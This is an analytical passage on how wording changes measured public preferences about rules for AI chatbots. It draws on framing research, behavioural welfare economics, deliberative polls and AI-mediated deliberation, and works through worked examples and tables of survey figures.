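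The other proposal, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses the reasons people write when they rate AI answers. *Beyond Preferences* shows why the ratings alone are not enough. In its example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase in English, while a longer one politely asks what the two words mean. The rater preferred the longer reply. From the rating alone, a developer might conclude that people like detail and write the wrong rule, but the rater explained that the short reply seemed snarky and dismissive.

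In this method, a language model turns each reason into one or more general principles, and software groups principles with similar meanings. The model then summarises the most typical principles in each group, and a scoring rule selects the final list. The researchers also apply the method to general statements of what AI should do, from the survey PRISM's participants completed before their conversations. In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one a model had inferred from ratings without reasons.

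People write in their own words, so no single phrase chosen by an organiser determines every answer, and grouping similar principles should make it matter less whether someone wrote "tell the truth" or "don't lie". But the model can change the meaning when it rewrites what people wrote. One PRISM participant wrote "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses", which became a general principle that AI should not provide such responses, although the participant had asked only about their own conversations. The method also depends on the original ratings, because it selects principles drawn from raters' reasons by how well they predict which answers people preferred. If the instructions to raters influenced those preferences, they could influence the choice of principles too.

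The reasons people give also seem to depend on when someone asks. Raters who explained a choice between two answers mostly wrote about directness and helpfulness. PRISM's participants, asked in advance about AI in general, mentioned tone, fairness and safety much more often. The comparison is not a clean test, because the two groups were different people and a rater who never sees a dangerous answer has little occasion to mention safety. But a developer who collected only one kind of reason would write a noticeably different constitution from one who collected only the other.

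## Asking the same question in several wordings

An organiser who suspects the wording decided a result can try other wordings in a split ballot. Economists have worked out what can be learned from the answers, mostly while studying savings and shopping.

### Options and frames

In the standard economic model, a person's choice depends only on the options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) make it depend also on a frame, which is information that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. They write the choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. Their examples of frames include the order of candidates on a ballot and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. In the dosage poll, A contains permitting the advice and prohibiting it, and f is the word "allow" or "forbid".

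Salant and Rubinstein also show that an observer who records people's choices without the frames can lose essential information. Someone who always picks the first acceptable option on a list will look undecided if the order keeps changing, but an observer who knew the order could predict every choice. A preference dataset should therefore store the exact instructions with each rating.

### Counting only choices that never reverse

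*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious way to rank options for a person whose choices conflict. The method ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any frame. The rule refers only to choices, so an analyst can use it without deciding whether the person has a true preference.

The resulting ranking cannot be circular. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, someone offered all three would have to choose one, but a better option would rule out each of them. A planner who follows the ranking is therefore safe from the money pump that Lichtenstein and Slovic described to their students.

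The drawback is that the ranking may contain very few comparisons. A person who takes the sure programme when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about deaths has no ranking of the two. Suppose a shopper would pay $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and $56 after seeing a high one. The shopper ranks the keyboard above $10 and below $60, but any sum between $16 and $56 is neither better nor worse than the keyboard.

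Adding a wording can reduce the number of pairs that people rank the same way under every wording, but not increase it. Ten proposed rules for a chatbot form 45 pairs. If each new wording reversed a fifth of the pairs that were still consistent, about 15 would be left after five new wordings and five after ten. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the ranking can be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict severely. They would let an analyst leave out choices based on a misunderstanding, such as one that depended on written information but was made in a room too dark to read it. Similarly, a pollster could drop a wording that many respondents misread in a comprehension check.

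Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, argue that an analyst can learn more by making an assumption about the kinds of errors people make. In one example, a voter ranks three parties Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another. Centre above Right is the only ordering common to both rankings. But if the voter's errors can only swap parties that are next to each other in the true ranking, that ranking must be Centre, Left, Right.

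They also show that two answers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose someone's true ranking of four options is c, a, b, d, but they answer c, b, a, d and later d, b, a, c. The first answer swaps the middle two options, and the second reverses the whole ranking, as if the person had mistaken which end of the scale was best. Both answers put b above a, although the person prefers a to b. The example depends on a particular assumption about errors, but mistaking one end of a scale for the other is common enough in surveys.

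The cautious rule often leaves few options. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2020) applied it to 102 students choosing between payment plans and to ten years of grocery shopping by 1,193 people living alone. All the shoppers and 53% of the students had made inconsistent choices. Even for these people, the rule narrowed each set of options to about 1.3 on average. But neither dataset came from an experiment on wording, and a poll on one closely balanced proposed rule makes only a single comparison. If a change in wording reverses that comparison, the cautious rule can't narrow the options at all.

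### Estimating how many people switch

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires each person's answers under every wording, but a split ballot records only one answer per person. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate the number of consistent choosers anyway. They make four assumptions:

- The wording does not change which outcome a person prefers.
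- Chance determines who sees which wording.
- People who would give the same answer under both wordings prefer that answer.
- Nobody moves against the wording, by choosing an option only when the wording makes it less attractive.

Let p1 be the share who choose an option under the wording that favours it, and p0 the share who choose it under the other wording. Anyone who chooses it under the unfavourable wording would also choose it under the favourable one, so p0 is the share who always choose it. Anyone who rejects it under the favourable wording would always reject it, and their share is 1 − p1. The rest, p1 − p0, switch. Among consistent choosers, the share who favour the option is

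p0 / (p0 + 1 − p1).

In the original disease problem, 72% chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and 22% when they read about deaths. On these assumptions, 22% would always choose it, 28% never would, and 50% would switch with the wording. Of the half who would choose consistently, 44% favour the sure programme. With only about 150 students per wording, that figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so a slight majority of this group could favour the sure programme.

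Newer data show different results. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports results for the problem from 42 countries during the pandemic, and *Online panels in social science research* compares workers on Mechanical Turk with members of Prime Panels, another online service. The last three columns show the results of applying Goldin and Reck's formulas to the published percentages.

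| Sample | Chose sure option, lives saved | Chose sure option, deaths | Never choose it | Switch | Consistent choosers who favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original students | 72% | 22% | 28% | 50% | 44% |
| 42 countries | 66.2% | 36.5% | 33.8% | 29.7% | 52% |
| Mechanical Turk | 73.7% | 41.0% | 26.3% | 32.7% | 61% |
| Prime Panels, passed screening | 63.7% | 37.1% | 36.3% | 26.6% | 51% |

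The two wordings produced opposite majorities in every sample, but the consistent choosers leaned towards the gamble in the first row and clearly favoured the sure option in the third. An estimate of what consistent people want therefore applies only to the population it came from.

### People who move the other way

The assumption that nobody moves against the wording is probably not strictly true. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, describe an earlier experiment in which the effect reversed among the few people who read the numbers as upper limits. Read that way, "at most 200 saved" sounds worse than the gamble, and "at most 400 die" sounds better. Carelessness can also make people appear to move against the wording. People in the kidney studies changed some of their answers even when the wording stayed the same. If 10% of people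 would give different answers under the two wordings by chance, about half of them would appear to move in that direction.

Let d be the share who move against the wording. They choose the option under the unfavourable wording and reject it under the favourable one, so the simple method mistakes them for consistent choosers on both sides. The correction subtracts d from each side:

share of consistent choosers who favour the option = (p0 − d) / (p0 + 1 − p1 − 2d).

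For the original disease problem, the results are as follows.

| Move against the wording | Always sure | Never sure | Switch in either direction | Consistent choosers who favour the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 28% | 50% | 44% |
| 5% | 17% | 23% | 60% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 70% | 40% |
| 20% | 2% | 8% | 90% | 20% |

The simple estimate adds the same number of people to both sides, so it is always too close to 50%. Goldin and Reck prove that this does not change which side has the majority. Apart from sampling error, the split ballot shows which side most consistent choosers favor, but not how large their majority is.

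Asking the same people both wordings would show how many change their answer in each direction. Researchers put a break or unrelated questions between the two wordings to make the similarity harder to notice. Wyszynski and Diederich (2023), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, used choices that 43 students had made in 480 versions of the disease problem. The disease, the odds and the number of people at risk varied, which made matching versions harder to spot. An AI developer could similarly hide two wordings of a rule in a long list, though few volunteers would answer 480 questions.

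### Why the consistent may differ from the rest

A developer wants to know what everyone affected by a rule prefers, including people whose answers change with the wording. If nobody switches away from the option a wording favors, the share of the whole population that prefers an option is between p0 and p1, or between 22% and 72% in the disease problem. If people can switch in either direction, the range widens to 0–94%.

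Most people can prefer an option even when only a minority chooses it under either wording. Suppose 85 out of 100 people want a chatbot to give dosage advice, but 45 of them say so only when asked about forbidding it and 40 only when asked about allowing it. The polls would show 45% and 40% support. Wording is unlikely to affect so many people in opposite ways, but a split ballot alone cannot rule it out.

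Goldin and Reck give two reasons why switchers may want different things from consistent choosers. A characteristic such as education may affect both what people want and how easily wording sways them. People may also resist a wording more when they care about the outcome. Suppose 40 out of 100 people strongly want dosage advice because they rely on it, while 60 mildly oppose it and half of those 60 switch. Among the 70 consistent choosers, 40 (57%) favour the advice, although 60% of the whole group oppose it.

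Their data on company pensions show how this can happen. Some employees had to opt in to the plan and others had to opt out. Most of the consistent employees, who would make the same choice either way, preferred to join. But employees who were more easily swayed by the default were even more likely to prefer joining, so counting only the consistent employees would have understated support for the plan.

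One remedy is to estimate support separately for groups that differ in education or experience, then weight each group by its share of the population. For example, a poll might cover two equally large groups. In the first group, 35% support a rule under the favourable wording and 30% under the other, so 32% of consistent choosers support it. In the second group, support is 90% and 40%, so 80% of consistent choosers support it. Averaging the two groups' estimates gives 56%, whereas pooling everyone first gives 48% because the first group contains more of the consistent choosers. The correction works only if switchers and consistent choosers within each group want the same thing.

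It is also unclear which characteristics to use. Mandel and Kapler found that none of their measures of thinking style predicted who would make the choice the wording encouraged, and Wyszynski and Diederich found no link between thinking style and the number of reversals. Education and political interest look more promising, given the results from the Dutch voting website.

Goldin and Reck's other remedy is an experiment that changes how easily wording sways people but not what they want. An organiser could give a random half of participants a strict time limit. Suppose 60% of participants are consistent with the limit and 80% without it, and the share who always support a rule rises from 25% to 40%. The extra time has made another 20% consistent, and three-quarters of them support the rule. The experiment would still not show what people prefer if they switch even with plenty of time.

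### Turning several answers into a decision

The table applies three possible calculations to the dosage poll and three invented rules, assuming that nobody moves against the wording.

| Proposed rule | Support, favourable wording | Support, unfavourable wording | Average | Among consistent choosers | Majority under both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit dosage advice | 56% | 42% | 49% | 49% | No |
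| Rule A | 81% | 74% | 77.5% | 80% | Yes |
| Rule B | 70% | 45% | 57.5% | 60% | No |
| Rule C | 46% | 38% | 42% | 41% | No |

The simplest way to combine the results from two wordings is to average them. Someone who supports a rule under one wording and opposes it under the other then counts as half a vote for each side. These half votes cancel out, so average support exceeds 50% exactly when more people support the rule under both wordings than oppose it under both. Averaging therefore always picks the same winner as counting only the people who answered consistently.

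Averaging across wordings and counting only consistent choosers can lead to different outcomes when a rule needs more than a simple majority. Goldin and Reck observe that averaging the results of two referendum wordings pulls the vote towards 50%. If 60% of people always support a rule, 15% never do and 25% switch with the wording, the average is 72.5%, but 80% of consistent choosers support it. With a 75% threshold, the rule would fail under averaging but pass if only consistent choosers counted. The 2023 constitution required about 85% agreement in each group, so the choice of method could have determined whether some statements passed.

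An average also depends on how many wordings of each type the organisers include. If they added a second question about forbidding the advice to the dosage poll, and 56% again would permit it, average support would rise to 51.3% and the advice would win. Bernheim and Rangel similarly reject counting frames because anyone can produce endless variations.

Reporting the range avoids this, because a near-copy of an existing wording barely changes the highest or lowest figure. The range also shows how much the result depends on the wording. But a company can't decide what to do from a range of 42% to 56% alone, and one that already has a preference can quote whichever end supports it.

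Requiring a majority under every wording protects people from a rule that won only because of its phrasing. The requirement gets harder to meet as organisers add wordings, and an opponent can block almost any closely contested rule by proposing a hostile wording. It also favours whatever happens without a rule. If neither permission nor prohibition passes, the developer still decides how the chatbot responds when a user asks about a dose.

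Organisers can also use the answers to the different wordings to decide what needs discussion. They would adopt Rule A, reject Rule C, and send Rule B and the dosage question to a group that can discuss both wordings. This seems the best use of the test, because it reserves expensive discussion for questions that a poll hasn't settled, and it keeps people involved if their answers changed with the wording.

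### Who chooses the wordings

All of these methods require someone to choose the wordings and judge that they are equivalent, and that choice can determine the result. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports tests of 81 variants of the framing effect on online and student samples. The usual pattern could grow, disappear or reverse depending on which facts the descriptions included. An organiser who picked two variants that produced the same results might wrongly conclude that wording did not matter.

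Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. A matchmaker who picks different men for two women is not inconsistent, because the matches are different outcomes. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A car's colour is the same whoever picks it, so it belongs to the option. An arbitrary number the chooser has just seen belongs to the act of choosing, so it is part of the frame.

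By that test, "allow" and "forbid" are frames in the dosage poll as long as the chatbot would behave identically after either result. They might not be frames in a collective constitution, because the voters' words can end up in the model's instructions. For example, "not threatening" and "least threatening" may lead a model to choose different answers. Organisers who want to test wording should therefore first decide what the model will be told, then vary only how they describe it to voters. They could also ask supporters and opponents of a rule to write one version each, then ask a separate group whether the two mean the same thing.

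Agreement across wordings does not prove that an answer is sound. Goldin and Reck's method treats any mistake people make under both wordings as a preference. If both versions of the dosage question stress that no doctor has approved the advice, any alarm this causes will affect both results. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent without answering the question the developer intended.

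### How many votes a test needs

Splitting a sample makes each result less precise. The smallest gap between two wordings that a test will reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the average level of agreement and n is the number of votes on each wording. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

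Participants in Huang and colleagues' pilot cast about 139 votes per statement. If the organisers had tested two wordings of each statement, each wording would have received roughly 70 votes. The smallest detectable gap between wordings would then have been 17 percentage points for a statement with 85% agreement and 24 points for an evenly divided one. A gap the size of Rugg's, 21 points between forbidding and not allowing, could have gone undetected.

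Detecting a five-point gap at 85% agreement takes about 800 votes per wording. Testing two wordings of all 275 statements would take 440,000 votes, or almost 11,600 people voting as often as the pilot's participants did.

Testing only the statements near the cut-off would take far fewer votes. The others can be skipped because no plausible rewording would get a statement that most people reject over the cut-off. A second round on the 40 closest statements would need about 64,000 votes, or 1,700 people. About two of the 40 would show a gap by chance, so the organisers should treat a gap as a reason to review a statement, not to remove it. Checking for the same gap within only the smaller opinion group would take nearly three times as many votes.

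The pilot was large enough to help settle whether the public's apparent preference for positive principles came from the phrasing. If every statement had appeared in a positive and a negative version, each form would have received about 19,000 votes. That is enough to detect an average difference of one to one and a half points, though the detectable difference would be somewhat larger because votes from the same person are related. The test would not have shown which statements did well because of their wording.

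Some wording effects will always be too small to detect but large enough to move a statement across a cut-off. Huang and colleagues mention that training could instead keep every statement and use those with higher scores more often, which would make these effects matter less. If a rewording lowered agreement from 86% to 84% in both groups, the statement would then lose about 5% of its influence instead of all of it.

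Among recent studies of AI ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues' small survey did use reworded items, but it could reliably detect only very large shifts. They recommend that preference datasets include equivalent items in varied wording from the start. A developer could check whether the most contested judgments change with wording by repeating a few dozen important items in other words, without rewording the entire dataset.

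## Deliberation as a remedy

A company can learn from several reworded polls that the public has no stable majority on dosage advice, but not what its chatbot should do. It might learn that from deliberation, which is civil discussion of the substance of the options in which each side gets a hearing. A participant who read "forbid" may sit next to one who read "allow" and discover that both answered the same question. They may then hear from someone who can't afford a doctor and from a pharmacist who has seen overdoses, and they have to give reasons that a person on the other side could accept. The views they hold afterward should depend less on whether the question said "forbid" or "allow".

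How much deliberation helps should depend on why the answers reversed. Someone who misread the question only needs to hear it reworded. Someone who answered from the one consideration that the word "forbid" brought to mind needs to hear the others. Someone who had no view may form one, which is what the architects in Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic's account hope for.

### Groups that have read one wording, or both

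The political scientist James Druckman tested this in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). He used four decision problems, including a version of the disease problem, each with two equivalent wordings. Some people read one wording and answered alone. Others read one wording and then the other, which Druckman called counter-framing. The rest discussed the problem in small groups, some in which everyone had read the same wording and others in which members had read different ones.

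People who saw a single wording and worked alone showed the usual large framing effects. Counter-framing removed most of the effect, and so did discussion among people who had read different wordings. Discussion among people who had all read the same wording reduced the effect less reliably.

Since reading the second wording alone worked about as well as a mixed discussion, much of the benefit may come from the information rather than the discussion. *Deliberation and Framing* similarly argues that citizens can get many of the advantages of deliberation by thinking through the competing frames that political parties offer. This matters to AI developers because printing a second wording is far cheaper than holding a weekend forum.

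In other experiments, the framing effect shrank in mixed groups, but the results for like-minded groups conflict. *From individual preference construction to group decisions* (Milch, Weber and colleagues, 2009) reviews two of these experiments. Neale and colleagues found in 1986 that groups showed a smaller framing effect than individuals. Paese and colleagues found in 1993 that the effect grew when a group received the wording its members had already seen alone, and shrank when the group received the opposite wording. In *Group diversity and decision quality* (2011), the effect grew in groups whose members had all read the same wording and fell to zero in mixed groups.

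| Experiment | Effect when everyone had read one wording | Effect when the group had met both |
|---|---|---|
| Neale and colleagues | Smaller than for individuals | Not tested |
| Paese and colleagues | Larger, at least for the gain wording | Smaller |
| Druckman | Smaller, but not reliably | Mostly gone |
| Milch and colleagues | About the same | Not tested |
| *Group diversity and decision quality* | Larger | Zero |

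When everyone in a group reads the same wording, majority voting can enlarge the wording's effect even if nobody changes their mind. In the original disease problem, 72% of students chose the sure programme after reading about lives saved, and 22% after reading about deaths. If students who read the same wording formed groups of five and decided by majority vote, about 86% of the groups that read about lives saved would choose the sure programme, compared with about 7% of the groups that read about deaths. Majority voting alone would widen the gap from 50 percentage points to 79. Discussion can widen it further, because people who lean one way mostly argue for that side.

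The zero difference in mixed groups may also be partly a result of combining the answers. If people who read different wordings agree on a joint answer, the difference between the two sets of readers necessarily disappears. This doesn't show that any of them would resist the next loaded question. A stronger test would be to question the members privately afterwards about a problem they had not discussed.

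Milch and colleagues found that groups showed a framing effect similar to that of individuals on the disease problem. They had expected groups to do better, because once one member points out that saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, the others can check it at once. The groups came from campus organisations and work teams whose members already knew one another, so they resembled real committees more than the usual groups of strangers do. In a second task, participants chose between a smaller prize today and a larger one in three months, with the choice described as either delaying the prize or bringing it forward. Groups that first saw this problem together showed a framing effect in the opposite direction from individuals.

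In experiments on foreign policy decisions, groups were as prone as individuals to well-known biases, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. A mixture of wordings seems to help, but an organiser can't assume that a diverse group will provide it.

Like-minded discussion has a worse reputation than these results alone justify. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examine claims that small groups make opinions more alike, polarise them by moving the average towards the nearer extreme, or let some members dominate. They found no strong or routine pattern of any of these in deliberative polls, where organisers assign people to groups at random, supply balanced briefings and train moderators. Online communities that choose their own members lack these protections.

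### What deliberative polls measure

In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of people, send them briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups, question competing experts and policymakers, and then answer the original questions again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses nine such polls to examine whether discussion brings people to a shared way of ordering the options.

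Without a shared ordering, majority voting can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Suppose the company is considering three rules for dosage questions: refuse, answer with a warning to see a pharmacist, or answer freely. A third of the public ranks them in that order. Another third prefers the warning, then answering freely, then refusing. The last third prefers answering freely, then refusing, then the warning. Majorities would choose refusing over the warning, the warning over answering freely, and answering freely over refusing. Whichever two rules the company puts to the vote first, the third will beat the winner, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

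This can't happen if everyone sees the rules as running from strict to permissive, has a favourite, and likes the others less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. (The last third of the public broke the pattern by putting the middle rule last.) With single-peaked preferences, the favourite of the median person beats every alternative. List and colleagues measured how close a group comes to this by finding the ordering of the options that fits the most people:

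S = people whose preferences are single-peaked on that ordering / all people.

If every possible ranking is equally common, S is 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four and 2/15 with five. The table shows how S changed on 13 issues.

| Earlier public attention | Subjects | Issues | Average S before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Texas electricity policies, sharing tax revenue in New Haven | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
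| Moderate | Goals for Texas electricity | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | Australian republic, British monarchy, New Haven airport | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The gains came on subjects that people had rarely discussed before, and most detailed rules for chatbots would be subjects of that kind. The gains were also larger among people who finished the weekend better informed (0.147, against 0.052 for the rest), which suggests that participants were learning and not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. Participants came closer to agreeing on what they disagreed about, but not on which option was best. On the measure List and colleagues used, agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

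A shared ordering keeps the order of the votes from affecting the result, but the wording of the question can still change it. With only two options, any set of preferences is single-peaked, because any two options fit on a line. The dosage poll therefore scores 1 under both wordings, even though the majority reverses. The same can happen with three options. Suppose everyone accepts the line from strict to permissive, and under one wording 40% most favour refusing, 30% the warning and 30% answering freely, so the median person wants the warning. If another wording changes those figures to 55%, 25% and 20%, the median person wants the chatbot to refuse, though S is still 1.

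The organisers' choice of words can itself produce the shared ordering. List and colleagues imagine participants learning that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and so coming to see energy policy as a trade-off between cost and the environment. A briefing that focused on jobs or power cuts could have led them to order the options along a different dimension. Some critics of this approach add that asking people to share one dimension leaves little room for pluralism.

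### Why a change of opinion is not enough

Deliberative polls often produce large changes of opinion. In List and colleagues' data, the option that beat all others in majority votes changed on eight of the 13 issues. But these changes don't show whether deliberation makes wording matter less, because participants answer the same questions in the same words in the first and last interviews.

The table shows three invented outcomes for a forum on dosage advice. The figures are the shares who would permit the advice.

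| | "Allow" wording | "Forbid" wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forum | 42% | 56% | 14 points |
| After, outcome 1 | 60% | 74% | 14 points |
| After, outcome 2 | 60% | 60% | None |
| After, outcome 3 | 42% | 42% | None |

An organiser who asked only the "allow" question would report the same 18-point rise in the first two outcomes, although deliberation removed the effect of wording in only one of them. In the third, the organiser would report that deliberation had changed nothing, although it had removed the effect of wording entirely.

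To tell these outcomes apart, organisers have to give each wording to a random half of the participants before the forum and again after it, then compare the gaps. Ideally, they would draw new halves the second time, so that fewer people can repeat a remembered answer. A control group that answered twice without attending would show how much the gap shrinks through practice alone, and some deliberative polls already have such groups. Organisers can also run experiments inside the event. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and tax revenue second, and the other half did the reverse, so researchers could attribute most of the increase in S to the discussions themselves.

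Sample size is the main obstacle. With 500 participants split evenly between two wordings, the formula for the smallest detectable gap gives a threshold of about 12.5 points on a closely divided question. The threshold for detecting a change in the gap is higher, at almost 18 points, because both gaps contain sampling error. The 14-point gap in the table could therefore disappear without the organisers being able to show it reliably. Participants also influence one another within their small groups, which raises the threshold further. Testing many proposals at once and averaging the results would help.

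A cheaper version would test both wordings only after deliberation. It could not show whether deliberation had reduced the effect of wording, but it would show whether the final result depended on the wording, which is what a company about to adopt a rule most needs to know.

### What organisers settle before anyone speaks

Participants can compare only the framings of a problem that someone raises. In *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects* (2014), the political theorists Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren argue that a dominant frame can cut deliberation short, because people respond to the frame instead of weighing reasons. They think citizens' panels can counter this if organisers design them to bring out competing frames. *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change* (Blue and Dale, 2016) draws on their work and points out that a frame settles much in advance, including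 which experts speak and which solutions are open for discussion.

Blue and Dale had both been involved in a project in Alberta that ran several public deliberations on climate change with randomly selected citizens. One panel, in Edmonton, dealt with energy and how to cut emissions, while another dealt with water and how to adapt to a changing climate. These topics made it unlikely that the first panel would recommend better protection against drought or the second a new source of electricity. The panels considered different questions, so the contrast isn't a framing effect, but it shows how much an organiser can influence recommendations by choosing the topic, even when the wording is neutral. Blue and Dale add that frames suited to technical reasoning tend to crowd out others, which is a clear danger in a forum where AI engineers write the briefing.

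Balanced arguments do not solve this problem. In *Framing a Deliberation*, Barisione (2012) distinguishes counterarguments, which dispute a conclusion within the organisers' way of seeing the issue, from counterframes, which offer another way of seeing it. If a forum asks how to reduce the harm from chatbots' medical advice, saying that the proposed safeguards are too strict is a counterargument, while asking what happens to patients when the chatbot refuses to answer is a counterframe. Barisione holds that a forum needs real counterframes, and the freedom to reframe the issue along the way, to avoid a heavily biased result.

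Recruitment also affects which framings participants consider. *What Would Dahl Say?* gives the example of adults whose children have left school. A new education policy may not affect them, but their experience could suggest other ways of framing it. Similarly, a forum on chatbots that recruited only current users would miss people who had tried one and stopped.

### Forums on AI

In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum where about 1,500 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should advise and interact with people. Later forums covered AI agents, which act for users as well as answering them, and included participants from other countries, including India. In October 2025 the lab extended the method from company policy to legislation with an event on a Colorado law.

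These forums follow the deliberative-polling model, asking participants the same questions before and after deliberation. Their published results do not appear to compare equivalent wordings, so they can show that informed participants changed their minds but not that the new opinions are less sensitive to phrasing. With 202 people, the national sample of October 2025 could have detected a gap between two wordings only if it was at least about 20 points. In an assembly of 40, such as the Swiss one, the gap would have to be at least about 44 points. Small assemblies would do better to have members read and discuss both wordings than to try to measure the difference between them.

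Online platforms could make small sample sizes less of an obstacle. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether automated deliberation can bring some of the benefits of small forums to the wider public. With thousands of participants, researchers could split the sample by wording and lose little precision. But automation also lets software influence how the discussion is worded.

### A mediator that chooses the words

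In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements a divided group might accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that the better argument would win in a fair discussion. Each participant writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. Using those predictions, the system runs a simulated election and presents the winning draft. Participants criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of comparisons, and groups were less divided after the process.

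The AI mediator searches for the wording that people are most likely to approve, whereas organisers would otherwise fix the wording and hope it is neutral. Suppose that phrasing alone moves support for a statement up or down by about five points (one standard deviation). The best of ten drafts would gain nearly eight points from its phrasing, even if all ten had the same meaning. Some of the agreement the mediator finds may therefore be due to phrasing. Participants can object to the draft, unlike poll respondents, but their objections start from a text the machine has written. Organisers could check for this effect by asking a new sample about the final statement and about an equivalent version written by someone who dislikes it.

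People may also accept a machine's phrasing without liking the result. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants exchanged descriptions with human or AI partners, and each group moved towards a shared description. People in groups with a high proportion of AI agents were the most willing to adopt the AI's expressions and the least satisfied with the consensus. The agents had this influence only if they started out aligned with one another and kept their wording stable. An organiser should therefore not assume that people who all use the same phrase are content with it.

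Newer systems, such as Google DeepMind's pluralistic agents, also speak for the participants. Anthis and colleagues had their 746 participants divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI system. Even in the direct discussion, each person talked with four AI agents and no other humans.

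Participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. Some of this may be the ordinary inconsistency of people answering twice, since no one answered again without either discussing the budget or being represented by an agent. Anthis and colleagues did not test equivalent wordings of the priorities, so the changes do not show whether participants had become less sensitive to wording.

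In the separate experiment with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent gained more influence by stating its person's preferred numbers plainly than by exaggerating them. People who know such tactics will have an advantage, however neutrally the organisers word the question. In the study with real participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting each agent's speaking turns, but they have not tested this.

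A group of agents may also be more like-minded than the people it represents. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings as a debate went on. If every agent runs on the same model and reads the same description of the issue, the group resembles the groups whose members all read the same wording, which discussion helped least.

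Agents would make it much easier to test whether wording changes the outcome of a discussion. An organiser could run the same discussion hundreds of times from the same interviews, changing only the description of the options, and no agent would remember the other version. But the language models would cause some of the difference in outcomes. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that some agents analyse identical numbers differently when the framing changes. The organiser would still have to put both wordings to the person to separate that person's sensitivity to wording from the agent's.

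## Behaviour as a substitute for stated answers

Polls, forums and agents that speak for people all start from what people say, which can depend on how they are asked. A developer might therefore watch what people do instead. Economists call this approach revealed preference: if someone could have either of two things and takes one, they prefer it. A company that followed this approach would offer one chatbot that gives dosage advice and another that refuses, and see which one people kept using.

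Supporters of this approach point out that people have to live with a bad choice of pension or chatbot, but not with a careless answer to a poll. Regular users have also seen a chatbot's answers and can compare them with the alternatives, whereas few people in a poll have asked a chatbot about a drug dose. Finally, choosing does not require people to put their values into words, so someone who cannot define "helpful" can still keep going back to a chatbot that helps.

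Amsalem and Zoizner's finding that political frames barely affect behaviour gives this view some support. But the gamblers in Las Vegas were experienced and bet their own money, and they still reversed their preferences.

### When one option is already ticked

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites a company where 86% of new employees joined the pension plan when it was the default, but only 50% did when they had to sign up. Taken alone, the first figure would make the plan look overwhelmingly popular, and the second would make opinion look evenly divided. If the two groups were otherwise alike, Goldin and Reck's method can combine the figures. Half would join either way and 14% never would, so 78% of the employees whose choice doesn't depend on the default favour the plan.

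*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default increased its uptake by d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points where the outcome was a yes or no. The effect was clearly positive in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and clearly negative in two. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. Following a recommendation can be sensible, but the choice then partly reflects people's beliefs about the views of whoever set the default, such as their employer.

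Journals may have published mainly the studies in which defaults worked. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for gaps in the pattern of results and estimated that eight studies with large effects were missing. Adding these raised the average effect to 0.80, but the researchers advise caution because such checks can mislead when results vary this much.

When other researchers corrected the wider literature on nudges (small changes in how people encounter a choice) for publication bias, they found much weaker effects. The table shows estimates from *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), which reanalysed an earlier review. The last column includes defaults.

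| Estimate of the average effect (d) | All nudges | Changes to the structure of a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Corrected, all results | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Corrected, only the most precise result per study | 0.11 | 0.23 |

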